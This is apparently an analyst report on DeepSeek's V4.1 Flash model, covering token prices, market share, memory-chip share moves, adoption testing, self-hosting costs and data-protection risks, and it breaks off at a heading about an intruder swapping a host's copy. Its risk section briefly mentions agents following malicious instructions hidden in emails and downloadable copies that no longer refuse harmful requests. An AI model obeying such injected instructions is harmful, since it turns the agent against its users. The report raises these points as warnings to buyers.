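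Prices near the top have still come down. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the first cut to Sol to August 21, before DeepSeek's release. Franzen puts GPT-6 Sol at half the token price of Claude Opus 5.5, which implies that Opus 5.5 costs about $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 5. The price of OpenAI's Sol models fell from 27–33 times V4.1 Flash's off-peak price to 13–17 times. But this partly reflects Sol's move to the middle of OpenAI's range, since the company now has a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

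Token prices can also exaggerate the difference in what customers pay for finished work. In August, output tokens from GPT-5.6 Luna cost over four times as much as those from V4 Flash. Artificial Analysis found that the two models had similar ability but a task cost a little less than twice as much on Luna, according to 华侨网. Artificial Analysis also found Opus 5 and Kimi K3 similar in both ability and cost per task, although Opus 5's token prices were two-thirds higher.

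### Did customers switch?

DeepSeek already had a large share of use on some platforms before it released V4.1 Flash. In the week from July 27 to August 2, V4 Flash processed 7.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model, and V4 Pro was in the top five. The coding agent OpenCode reported 8 trillion tokens for V4 Flash in a single day, with use up about 30% after the model's finished version came out. *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'* (Shen, 2026), a Global Times article, is the source for both platforms' figures. They support the view that DeepSeek was already putting pressure on competitors in the summer, but they don't show whether V4.1 Flash won more customers, since it came out almost six weeks later.

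OpenRouter's data cover only a small part of the market. They exclude customers who buy directly from a model's developer or through a cloud provider, and companies that run open weights on their own machines. OpenCode's figure for one day was larger than OpenRouter's for a week, and the DeepSeek cluster described earlier handles about 150 times as many tokens a day as V4 Flash averaged on OpenRouter in that summer week. OpenRouter's users can also switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than the average customer.

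A large share of tokens can also bring in little money. If V4 Flash's 7.1 trillion tokens had the same mix as the agent session, they would have cost customers about $76,000 at DeepSeek's prices at the time. The same tokens on Claude Opus 5 would have cost $6.4 million. A competitor could therefore lose first place on OpenRouter to DeepSeek without losing much revenue, unless the customers who switched had been paying flagship prices.

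## Why did memory-chip shares fall after the release?

Some investors feared that DeepSeek's memory savings would reduce demand for memory chips, but this fear probably caused only a small part of the fall. Samsung Electronics lost 3.5% and SK Hynix 2.2% on September 11, 2026, the first full day of trading in Seoul after the release. Both shares often move by more than that in a day, and oil prices and bond yields also rose sharply. A much larger fall in October had other causes.

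Samsung and SK Hynix make HBM, ordinary computer memory (DRAM) and the flash chips used in SSDs. Micron is their main American competitor, and SanDisk makes flash.

### How the shares moved

| Date in 2026 | Share-price moves | Causes reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Samsung −0.2%, SK Hynix −0.2% | Oil prices, fear of inflation |
| September 10 | Zhipu −10.3%, MiniMax −9.0% | DeepSeek's price cut and planned listing |
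| September 11 | Samsung −3.5%, SK Hynix −2.2% | DeepSeek's memory savings, oil prices, bond yields |
| September 14, before US trading opened | Micron −6.0%, SanDisk −6.3%, SK Hynix's US shares −7.5% | Calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development |
| October 13, during trading | SK Hynix down over 6%, Samsung nearly 5% | A new Chinese memory design, the end of share buybacks |

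A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026), linked the September 11 fall to V4.1 Flash. It said DeepSeek's statement about HBM had added to existing concerns about technology shares and US interest rates. Shares in the Taiwanese memory makers Nanya and Winbond also fell after the release, according to 三立新聞網's *DeepSeek籌備上市！估值上看11兆 新模型嚇壞記憶體股*.

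### Why investors expected lower demand

If each session needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD space, a provider can serve the same customers with fewer memory chips. Insider Monkey's investor article *DeepSeek Cut Its KV-Cache HBM Need 75% and SSD Need 87.5%* points out that the case for memory shares assumes memory demand will rise with AI use, an assumption that V4.1 Flash gives reason to doubt.

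Even a small drop in demand could hurt memory makers, because their profits depended on a shortage. *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (葉, 2026) cites forecasts by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026 and a further 58–63% in the second. If both forecasts were right, prices roughly tripled in six months. When buyers compete for scarce chips, a slight easing of the shortage can lower prices a lot, so a memory maker could sell nearly as many chips and still earn much less.

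High prices also give AI companies a reason to design models that need less memory. DeepSeek has published its design, so competitors can copy it.

### What a smaller cache does to memory demand

The cut applies to the KV cache and not to the model's weights, which take up the same space however many customers the provider has:

memory needed = weights + number of sessions × cache per session

Suppose a provider needs 500 gigabytes for the weights, about what V4.1 Flash needs, and serves 1,000 coding agents with records of 448,000 tokens each. If the agents' caches are the size of V4 Flash's, they need another 1,600 gigabytes. The table shows the effect of shrinking the caches to a quarter of that size. The last column assumes that every 1,000 agents need their own copy of the weights, because more agents also require more computation and therefore more chips.

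| Sessions | Caches | Total with one copy of the weights | Total with one copy per 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, old cache | 1,600 GB | 2,100 GB | 2,100 GB |
| 1,000, smaller cache | 400 GB | 900 GB (−57%) | 900 GB (−57%) |
| 2,000, smaller cache | 800 GB | 1,300 GB (−38%) | 1,800 GB (−14%) |
| 6,000, smaller cache | 2,400 GB | 2,900 GB (+38%) | 5,400 GB (+157%) |

If the provider needs only one copy of the weights, memory demand returns to its old level when the number of sessions quadruples. If it has to add copies, demand reaches that level with 2.3 times as many sessions.

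The real change from V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash saves less memory than the change in the example, because the weights grew from 160 to 511 gigabytes. For 1,000 agents, total memory falls by 48%, from 1,760 to 911 gigabytes.

HBM also comes as a fixed part of an AI chip, so a provider that needs less of it can serve more customers on each chip. HBM sales fall only if providers then buy fewer AI chips or chip makers put less memory in each one.

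The investors' argument is stronger for SSDs. DeepSeek's cache storage system holds about 113 million gigabytes, so the model's weights are negligible by comparison. If caches are an eighth of the size, a provider that stores them for just as long would need eight times as much traffic to fill the same drives.

### Will other companies copy the design?

DeepSeek's own purchases are too small to matter much to Samsung or SK Hynix. The cluster described earlier has about 2,000 chips, and the largest American cloud companies buy far more. Demand would fall noticeably only if other developers adopted similar designs, and they can't simply add DeepSeek's to an existing model. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash from scratch to use it.

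DeepSeek had already made a much larger cut in April, when V4 Flash shrank the global cache about 14-fold. Yet the Korean stock market kept rising after the April release and peaked on June 22. Investors who sold because of the September cut had ignored the larger one, although other developments may have hidden any effect of the April cut on the market.

Taipei Times reported that most investors saw the news as a short-term setback. Ha SeokKeun, chief investment officer of Eugene Asset Management, acknowledged that it could raise concerns about chip demand in the near term, but expected new models from Meta and OpenAI to matter more because they would increase actual use of AI.

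### Does cheaper AI mean more use?

葉 reports that some analysts argue cheaper AI will lead more companies to build it into their products, which could increase total memory demand. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

The September price cut alone is unlikely to have quadrupled use. It made the agent session from the section on prices 33% cheaper off-peak, so each 1% fall in price would have had to raise use by about 3.5%, which is a very strong response.

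Use can also grow for reasons other than lower prices. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.ai and the GLM models, said that customers' token use on its platform rose more than 40-fold between the start of the year and August 31 while its average price doubled, according to 钛媒体's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代*. One fast-growing company doesn't represent the market, and more tokens don't always mean more simultaneous sessions, but growth on that scale would far outweigh a fourfold saving.

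### How much of the fall was due to DeepSeek?

South Korean market reports from September 11 explained the fall without mentioning DeepSeek. The KOSPI, South Korea's main stock index, opened 3.3% lower and closed down 1.8%, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares dip 1.76% on rising oil prices, inflation woes* (2026). The American Nasdaq index had lost 0.65% overnight.

*KOSPI falls on higher oil prices, global bond yields* (Lee, 2026) reported that oil had risen above $100 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had jumped by 0.12 percentage points to 4.96%. Higher yields make shares less attractive, especially those whose value depends on profits several years away.

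Four details suggest that DeepSeek's part was small:

- **Timing.** DeepSeek's new prices took effect at 1 p.m. Seoul time on September 10, two and a half hours before the stock market closed. Samsung and SK Hynix each lost less than 0.2% that day, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares end lower on inflation fears* (2026). Investors may not have noticed the memory figures until later, however.
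- **Foreign selling.** Foreign investors sold a net 2.49 trillion won of Korean shares on September 10 and 2.29 trillion on September 11. They were already selling heavily before most of them could have reacted to the release.
- **SK Hynix's smaller fall.** SK Hynix is Nvidia's main supplier of HBM, so a fear about HBM should have hurt it more than Samsung. It fell less, and only slightly more than the index.
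- **Normal volatility.** Daily moves of 5% or more were still common for both shares, according to Bloomberg.

Samsung fell twice as much as the KOSPI, so the release may have had some effect. Because the two companies make up a large part of the index, comparing them with it understates how much worse they did than other Korean shares.

The bigger fall on September 14 had a different trigger. Over the weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower improvement of AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. No large cloud company had cut its spending plans. *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff as Anthropic and OpenAI Chiefs Urge Slower* (Moadel, 2026) reports that a fund of memory shares fell 7%, while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 fell 2%. The table's figures for September 14 come from 财闻's *SK海力士大跌7.51%！一场关于AI快慢的争论，重创全球存储板块* (2026).

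Seoul's chip shares partly recovered on September 16 as investors bought at lower prices, The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks snap 4-day losing streak on chip bargain hunting* (2026) reported. By September 29, Samsung was at 272,500 won, above its September 10 close of 269,000. SK Hynix, at 1.76 million won, was still about 5% below its September 10 close, according to Park (2026), in *KOSPI slips as US bond yields, oil prices weigh on investor sentiment*. If fear of lower memory demand caused Samsung's fall, its effect on the share price was temporary.

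### Why Chinese AI companies fell further

The release probably had a clearer effect on DeepSeek's competitors. Zhipu fell 10.3% and MiniMax 9.0% in Hong Kong on September 10, while the city's technology index fell only 2%. 曾 (2026), in *恒科跌超2%再次逼近年内低点 ，大模型双雄集体大跌 发生了什么？*, linked the falls to DeepSeek's lower prices and its planned listing, which could draw money away from the two companies. Morgan Stanley thought the price cut was unlikely to start a destructive price war.

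Both companies increasingly depend on selling tokens. Zhipu earned 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its API and developer platform. As 钛媒体 explains, a developer can switch to DeepSeek by changing an access key and a web address, then retesting the program, so a cheaper competitor can quickly take business from them.

Investors had begun to worry about this before the release. The investment bank Jefferies had raised its revenue forecasts for Zhipu but lowered its target price for the shares. Jefferies now valued the API business at 30 times annualized revenue instead of 50, so Zhipu would need 67% more API revenue to justify the same valuation. By September 11, Zhipu's shares had fallen 34% since the start of the month and MiniMax's had fallen 23%, so the release accounts for only part of their decline.

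Both fell again on September 14. Yicai attributed this to Zhipu's plan to raise about $5 billion and to the calls for slower AI development. Alibaba's shares had fallen the week before because of the US dispute over copying the outputs of AI models.

### The larger fall in October

By October 13, SK Hynix's shares had fallen 45% from their June 22 level, according to an article on 凤凰网. A month earlier, Samsung and SK Hynix were both a little more than 25% below their record highs.

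*SK Hynix Sinks 6% as Seoul Selloff Extends to Fifth Session* (Moadel, 2026) reported that an announcement by the Chinese memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) triggered the latest losses. CXMT said it had made progress on a DRAM design that shrinks each memory cell by about a third, which could fit 50% more memory into the same area. It planned to launch server memory based on the design by the end of the year. CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue had already grown from 4% to 10% in a year.

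Samsung and SK Hynix had also stopped supporting their share prices with buybacks. They finished their planned purchases of about 55 trillion won (nearly $40 billion) weeks early. Samsung's ended on October 6, and the KOSPI lost about 8% over the next three trading days. Bond yields were at their highest in decades, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares end lower on tech losses amid rising bond yields* (2026).

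Investors were selling even though Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was almost nine times as high as a year earlier. Share prices already reflected an expectation that the shortage would continue into 2027 or even 2028. CXMT cast doubt on that expectation by promising more supply. V4.1 Flash could do the same by reducing demand, but neither 凤凰网 nor Moadel listed the model among the causes.

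Fears about cheap AI models also predated V4.1 Flash. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell by up to 9.5% on July 28, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026). Investors were worried about the financing of AI data centres, Chinese advances in chips, and whether low-cost models would reduce demand for advanced chips.

### What happened after R1 in January 2025

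DeepSeek's R1 model, released on January 20, 2025, caused a much larger fall. The company's app soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. SK Hynix fell almost 10% on January 31, when Seoul's market reopened after a holiday.

The worry then was mainly about training. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost less than $6 million in chip time. Investors concluded that American companies might not need as many chips as they planned to buy.

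Chip demand rose instead, partly because the long reasoning of models like R1 takes more computation for each answer. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended that October. SK Hynix's shares rose from about 200,000 won on the day of the fall to 1.85 million won on September 10, 2026.

This history shows that a more efficient model need not reduce chip sales. But efficiency may not have caused the growth, since AI companies were already planning to spend much more before R1 came out. Memory makers were also in a different position in September 2026, because their profits depended on prices that had risen steeply during a shortage. If prices fell, they could lose a lot of income even while AI companies kept buying more chips.

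## What should a company test and count before adopting it?

A company should test V4.1 Flash on its own tasks, in the agent harness it already uses, and count the staff time spent checking results as well as the price of tokens. In DeepSeek's tests, changing only the harness moved the model's coding score by almost nine points. If both models succeed as often as they do on benchmarks, V4.1 Flash costs less overall than GPT-5.6 Sol unless checking one attempt costs more than about $330. Companies that run the model on their own chips gain control over it, but few will save money.

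### Will existing software work with it?

DeepSeek's API accepts requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses formats and in Anthropic's Messages format, so a program written for either company's models can often connect after changing only a few settings. The model name for V4.1 Flash is `deepseek-flash`. The older names `deepseek-v4-flash` and `deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp` also connect to it, but DeepSeek calls this temporary, so programs that use them need updating.

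A reply can be up to 384,000 tokens long, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gave the same limit for the V4 models. A reply that long would cost 23 cents off-peak.

An output limit that is too low causes more trouble. Unless the program turns thinking off, the model's reasoning can use up the whole limit and leave the program with an empty answer. vLLM warns that this looks like a broken model, and notes that DeepSeek allowed at least 256,000 output tokens in its published tests.

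Heavy users should also check how many requests they can send at once. Two days before the launch, DeepSeek allowed 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4 Flash and 500 for V4 Pro.

The model accepts any number of images per request but uses at most 1,024 tokens for each. One token covers a square of 42 by 42 pixels, so the model processes at most about 1,344 by 1,344 pixels per image. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has almost five times as many pixels and would have to shrink to less than half its height and width. Companies that process scanned contracts or technical drawings should test whether the model reads small print correctly, and may have to split pages into several images.

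On November 13, DeepSeek added web search, link reading and text extraction from PDF and Office files to its API. These functions run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with the downloaded weights, so a company that relies on them will have to replace them if it moves to another host.

### What changes outside DeepSeek's API?

Most open models come with a chat template, a small file that defines how the serving software combines instructions, messages and tool results into the single text that the model reads. V4.1 Flash has no template in the usual format, Jinja. vLLM has its own code for this, which operators select with `--tokenizer-mode deepseek_v41`. Software that relies on a template may fail to run the model or format its input wrongly. V4.1 Flash also writes its tool requests in DeepSeek's own tag format instead of the more common JSON, so the software needs a parser for that format.

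vLLM has supported the model since version 0.30.0 but recommends 0.31.0 or later, which fixes a problem with moving the KV cache off the chip. Some AMD chips need development builds. SGLang, the other main option, supported the model from launch day. LMSYS tested it on four Nvidia GB300 chips and on eight H200s.

The names of the effort settings, which control how long the model reasons, have different meanings on DeepSeek's API and in vLLM:

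| Name in the request | Effort on DeepSeek's API | Effort in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| low | 50 | 25 |
| high | 75 | 50 |
| xhigh | – | 75 |
| max | 100 | 100 |

A company that moves from DeepSeek to a host using vLLM's defaults, and keeps reasoning effort set to "high", will get shorter reasoning and probably somewhat worse answers. It could easily blame the host's hardware or compression for the difference. vLLM also accepts a number from 1 to 100, and using one avoids the problem.

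### How much does the harness matter?

DeepSeek tested the launch version on the same tasks in eight harness setups, all at maximum effort, and reported the results in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and Codex is OpenAI's. PTC is a mode of DeepSeek's harness in which the model calls tools by writing short programs.

| Harness | Tools | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
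|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | Command line only | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Command line only | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 26 tools | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | Its own set | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 24 tools, called from programs | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | Files, command line, search | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | Its own set, adapted by DeepSeek | 65.6 | 84.1 |
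| OpenCode | Files, command line, delegation | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The model's results differ enough between harnesses to matter to a buyer, though it works in all of them and DeepSeek concludes that its abilities transfer well. On DeepSWE, it fails 34.5% of tasks in OpenCode and 25.8% in mini-SWE, so an OpenCode user has a third more failures to deal with. An official launch partnership with DeepSeek doesn't guarantee a good result, since OpenCode had one.

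Switching from the worst harness to the best adds 8.7 points, about as much as raising effort from 25 to 100, but may cost nothing extra.

The two setups that offer only a command line came first and second on both tests. Extra tools may distract the model, or its training may have favoured simple setups, but DeepSeek didn't test either explanation. DeepSeek's headline scores for most coding tests come from these two setups, so companies that give the model more tools will probably see somewhat lower scores.

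Harness differences also complicate comparisons between versions. The October update scored 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 31.2 at launch, but DeepSeek ran the update in Claude Code and the launch version in its own Minimal setup. The model did slightly worse in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the harness probably doesn't explain the rise, but how much of the 11-point gain came from the new weights is unknown. DeepSeek also tuned the update for its own harness and Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, so users of other harnesses may see smaller gains.

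Token use also varies. On DeepSWE, as effort rises, Claude Code uses comparatively few extra tokens, while DeepSeek's Minimal setup uses the most and improves the most. A test should therefore record token use as well as successes.

### How DeepSeek almost replaced V4 Pro

Even a careful test is valid only for the model that the company actually tested. In September, DeepSeek planned to give V4 Pro's customers a different model under the same name:

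- **September 9:** DeepSeek told customers that once V4.1 Flash was out, it would send all V4 Pro requests to the new model at the lower Flash price, until V4.1 Pro was ready. The Hacker News thread *DeepSeek launching v4.1 flash cheaper and more capable than v4 pro* (2026) quotes the notice.
- **September 10:** DeepSeek postponed the change to noon Beijing time on September 14. Its email, which lionkor (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, posted in full or in part, invited customers to report problems from their own comparisons.
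- **September 11:** DeepSeek dropped the plan. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) reported that evening that V4 Pro would stay available after September 14 with the same billing.

DeepSeek confirmed the reversal in its change log and gave user demand as the reason, but didn't say what users objected to. In November, the launch announcement, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, still described the redirection, so customers who relied on that page would have believed V4 Pro was gone.

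In its email, DeepSeek justified the plan by saying that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro on all key metrics. That was fair for agent tasks, but V4 Pro recalls facts much better. For a company that used V4 Pro to answer factual questions without a search tool, the plan would have lowered the bill but led to more wrong answers, with no error message.

V4 Pro's future is still uncertain. DeepSeek has promised notice of further changes but has not said how long it will keep the model.

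### How to notice when a model changes

DeepSeek often changes the model behind a name. From December 2024 to April 2026, `deepseek-chat` pointed to seven models in turn, from V3 to V4 Flash. On October 17, DeepSeek moved `deepseek-flash` to new weights, and its instructions listed no separate name for the launch version. Recording the model name with each request would not have revealed that change.

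A better safeguard is to run a fixed set of the company's own tasks every week and whenever the change log has a new entry. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the company should compare success rates instead of exact wording. With 200 tasks and a usual success rate of 80%, two runs of an unchanged model will typically differ by about four percentage points. A fall of three points is probably chance, but a fall of eight or more is worth investigating.

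Average output length can reveal a change in the model sooner than the success rate does. DeepSeek said the October update produces shorter output, so a company that tracked tokens per task might have noticed the update even if its success rate had barely moved.

Companies that need the model to stay the same for months can use a host that commits to a dated version, or download the weights. DeepSeek publishes the launch version and the October update separately, and the licence lets companies keep their own copies. They still have to specify the version, because vLLM's guide now defaults to the October weights.

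### DeepSeek, another host or one's own hardware?

The table compares the three routes, using the agent session priced at $0.75 earlier. The host prices are from October 8.

| | DeepSeek's API | Another host | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the agent session | $0.75 off-peak, $1.50 at peak | $0.69 to $2.70 at the hosts compared earlier | Depends on how busy the chips are |
| Who chooses the version | DeepSeek | Usually the host | The company |
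| Web search and file reading | Available from DeepSeek | Varies | The company adds its own |
| What to check first | Change log and peak hours | Version, compression, context limit and cache-hit price | Steady demand and staff |

Each route also puts the data in different hands, so legal limits may rule one out before price matters.

One of the first two routes is the sensible starting point for most companies. Neither requires upfront spending, and a company can try both with the same tasks.

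For companies that want to run the model themselves, vLLM's minimum of 614 gigabytes of chip memory is the 511-gigabyte download plus a fifth for working space. Fewer chips are enough if the Engram tables sit in ordinary memory:

| Hardware | Where the weights sit |
|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H200 chips | All on the chips |
| 4 Nvidia GB200 chips | All on the chips |
| 4 Nvidia H200 or AMD MI300X chips | Engram in ordinary memory |
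| 2 Nvidia B200, B300, GB200 or GB300 chips | Engram in ordinary memory |
| 2 AMD MI355X chips | Engram in ordinary memory |
| 1 Nvidia GB300 chip in a DGX Station | Engram and some of the experts in ordinary memory |

LMSYS doesn't give a minimum hardware setup for SGLang, but the two setups it tested are similar in size to the larger ones here. The vLLM measurements used the launch version, but the October update has the same design and size, so it should fit the same hardware.

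### When would one's own hardware be cheaper?

Rented chips cost the same whether or not they are busy, while an API charges only for use. The chips must therefore be busy for a certain share of the time to pay for themselves:

break-even utilization = chip cost per hour ÷ API price of the work a busy chip does in an hour

One chip running at the maximum speeds reported for DeepSeek's own servers would need 25 seconds to read the session's new input and 31 seconds to write its output, so it could complete 64 sessions an hour. Those 64 sessions would cost $48 at the off-peak prices of DeepSeek's API. A smaller operator will be slower because it has fewer users to serve at once. The table uses the higher rents mentioned earlier, $4 and $8.60 per chip-hour.

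| Speed compared with DeepSeek's maximum | API price of one hour's work | Break-even at $4 | Break-even at $8.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $48.00 | 8% | 18% |
| 50% | $24.00 | 17% | 36% |
| 20% | $9.60 | 42% | 90% |
| 10% | $4.80 | 83% | Never |

These percentages are too favourable to self-hosting, because they leave out staff and cache storage and assume that a cache hit takes no chip time. But a company that would otherwise pay DeepSeek's peak prices needs only half the utilization shown.

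If a company rents four H200 chips at $4 each per hour, it pays $384 a day. The same money buys 512 large agent sessions from DeepSeek off-peak, so a hundred programmers would each have to run about five such sessions every day for the rent to match DeepSeek's price. If they all work the same eight hours, each chip has to complete 16 sessions an hour, a quarter of DeepSeek's maximum speed. The rent comes to about $140,000 a year, and hiring an engineer to look after the server could double that.

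A single-chip machine has even less chance of competing on price. vLLM measured about 420 output tokens per second on the DGX Station with 16 simultaneous streams of ordinary prose. Even if reading the input took no time, that is enough for three sessions an hour, worth $2.27 at off-peak prices. To compete, the machine would have to cost less than that per hour to own and run, and be busy day and night. It may still suit a company that can't let its data leave the building.

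### What does a finished task cost?

A cheap model can be expensive to use if its work often has to be redone. If a company repeats a task until the result passes review, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. The average cost of a finished task is therefore:

cost per finished task = (model cost + review cost) per attempt ÷ success rate

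For example, suppose V4.1 Flash costs $0.75 per attempt and succeeds 65.6% of the time, which is its DeepSWE score in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $38 for the same session and scored 73.0% in DeepSeek's comparison.

| Review cost per attempt | V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.14 | $52.05 |
| $50 | $77.36 | $120.55 |
| $100 | $153.58 | $189.04 |
| $330 | $504.19 | $504.11 |
| $500 | $763.34 | $736.99 |

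If automated tests do all the checking, V4.1 Flash is about 46 times cheaper. If a programmer spends an hour on each attempt at $100 an hour, it is only 19% cheaper, because review makes up nearly the whole cost. The two models cost the same when review costs *r* dollars per attempt:

*r* = (0.656 × 38 − 0.730 × 0.75) ÷ (0.730 − 0.656) ≈ 330

At $100 an hour, that is more than three hours of review for each attempt, which few coding tasks need.

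The break-even point depends heavily on the gap in success rates. The table applies the same formula to other results, with Claude Opus 5 at $47.50 per session.

| V4.1 Flash | Compared with | Success rates | V4.1 Flash is cheaper until review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mini-SWE, DeepSWE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2% and 73.0% | Always cheaper |
| In Claude Code, DeepSWE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.8% and 73.0% | $810 |
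| In Codex, DeepSWE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% and 73.0% | $330 |
| October update, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% and 51.8% | $210 |
| Launch version, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 31.2% and 51.8% | $70 |

On the hardest tasks, Opus 5 is the better buy if each attempt takes enough of a programmer's time. That threshold was less than an hour at launch and rose to about two hours with the October update. A company could reasonably use V4.1 Flash for routine work and a stronger model for difficult work.

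The token price hardly matters when comparing V4.1 Flash with other cheap models. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.95 for the session with short prompts and scored 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It is a better choice than the launch version of V4.1 Flash if review costs more than three cents, but the October update is better than Haiku at any review cost.

### How far to trust the $330 figure

The calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. If V4.1 Flash used twice as many, the break-even point would fall only from about $330 to $322.

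It also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In practice, a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. In the extreme case, a model solves some tasks every time and others never, so retrying is pointless and a programmer has to finish the failed tasks by hand. The cost per task is then:

model cost + review cost + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing the task by hand

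Both models now need one review per task, so the review cost doesn't affect the choice. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $37.25 more per task, but the share of tasks left for the programmer is 7.4 percentage points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol is the better buy if a task costs more than about $500 to do by hand, or five hours at $100 an hour. Many coding tasks take longer than that, so the assumption about how long a task takes by hand matters more than the one about tokens.

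The benchmark success rates are the weakest part of the calculation. The 65.6% comes from a test in the Codex harness, while DeepSWE's official setup uses mini-SWE, and GPT-5.6 Sol might score differently in another harness. A company's own tasks may also be much easier or harder than DeepSWE's. The formula works only if reviewers catch every failure. If a faulty change reaches customers, the damage can cost far more than either model, which favours the model with fewer failures.

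### A short test plan

1. **Check compatibility with about 20 tasks.** Include tool use, images and long replies, and send them through the same route and harness that the company intends to use. Set the effort level as a number where the host allows it.
2. **Collect about 300 recent tasks with known good results.** With fewer, a gap as small as 65.6% against 73.0% is hard to tell from chance. That many sessions would cost about $225 on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $11,400 on GPT-5.6 Sol, so it makes sense to try the cheap models first and use automated checks wherever possible.
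3. **Run the tasks on V4.1 Flash, the current model and one other cheap model.** Record successes, all three kinds of tokens, running time and minutes of review. Repeat some of the failed tasks to see whether a second attempt helps.
4. **Add cases that DeepSeek's published tests barely cover.** These include finding details in texts of more than 64,000 tokens and continuing a long conversation after an hour's break.
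5. **Calculate the cost of a finished task with both formulas.** If the results are close, try a simpler harness before paying for a more expensive model.
6. **Keep 200 of the tasks as a weekly check.** Decide in advance how large a drop will trigger a switch, and keep a second model ready to take over.

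## What security, legal and safety risks come with it?

DeepSeek stores users' prompts in China and may train on them. A company can avoid this by using another host or its own hardware, but other risks remain wherever the model runs. Anyone can download a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests, agents built on the model may follow malicious instructions hidden in an email, and the model is among the strongest open models at hacking. Few outsiders have tested the safety of V4.1 Flash, so most of the evidence concerns V4 Pro.

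### What DeepSeek does with users' data

Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek collects, processes and stores personal data in China (DeepSeek, 2026). The policy was last updated on February 10 and still applied on November 20. DeepSeek uses what people enter to train and improve its models, and keeps those inputs for as long as they have an account. It may also share data with service providers, other companies in its group and public authorities. DeepSeek tells users not to enter sensitive data, such as health information.

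Users of the app can apparently opt out of having their data used for training. BAA Atlas' *Does DeepSeek train on your data?* describes a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default. Turning it off doesn't change where DeepSeek stores their data.

European regulators have limited power over this arrangement. Many foreign companies collect data through a European subsidiary, which regulators can act against, but DeepSeek does not, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Users' data goes straight to China, and the Chinese company alone is responsible for it. DeepSeek has appointed a representative in the EU and the UK to receive requests, but regulators would still have to enforce their decisions against a company in China.

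The policy does not cover the customers of businesses that build products on DeepSeek's API. Those businesses are responsible for their customers' data. For example, a bank whose chatbot sends complaints to the API has to tell its customers and make sure it can legally send their data to China. It should also check DeepSeek's developer terms, including whether DeepSeek may train on the text.

### Legal limits on using DeepSeek

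Legal limits can come from privacy law, rules for public bodies or a customer's contract, and they differ by country. Fortune (2025) reported that South Korea's privacy regulator announced in February 2025 that DeepSeek's app was no longer available in local app stores while officials examined how the company handled data. That measure concerned an earlier version of the service and doesn't show what the rules are in late 2026, so companies need to check the current rules in each country where they operate.

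The US Congress is also looking at companies that use Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on a seven-month investigation. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their recommendations include tracking where Chinese models are running and setting lasting rules for them. These proposals are not law, but a company that supplies the US government should expect questions about the models in its products.

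### What changes when someone else runs the model?

The downloaded weights can't send data to DeepSeek by themselves. The table shows which risks disappear on each route.

| Risk | DeepSeek's service | Another host | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores the text in China | Yes | No, unless the host passes it on | No |
| Another company may train on the text | Yes | Depends on the host's terms | No |
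| Someone else can change the model | DeepSeek | The host or an intruder | Only an intruder |
| Weak refusals, hijacked agents, political bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules against Chinese models | Would apply | Would apply | Would apply |

Some other hosts, such as Baidu, are Chinese too, so a buyer should ask any host where its servers are and which country's law applies.

A company that runs the model itself also takes on the host's duties. These include access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

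### How an intruder swapped one host's copy

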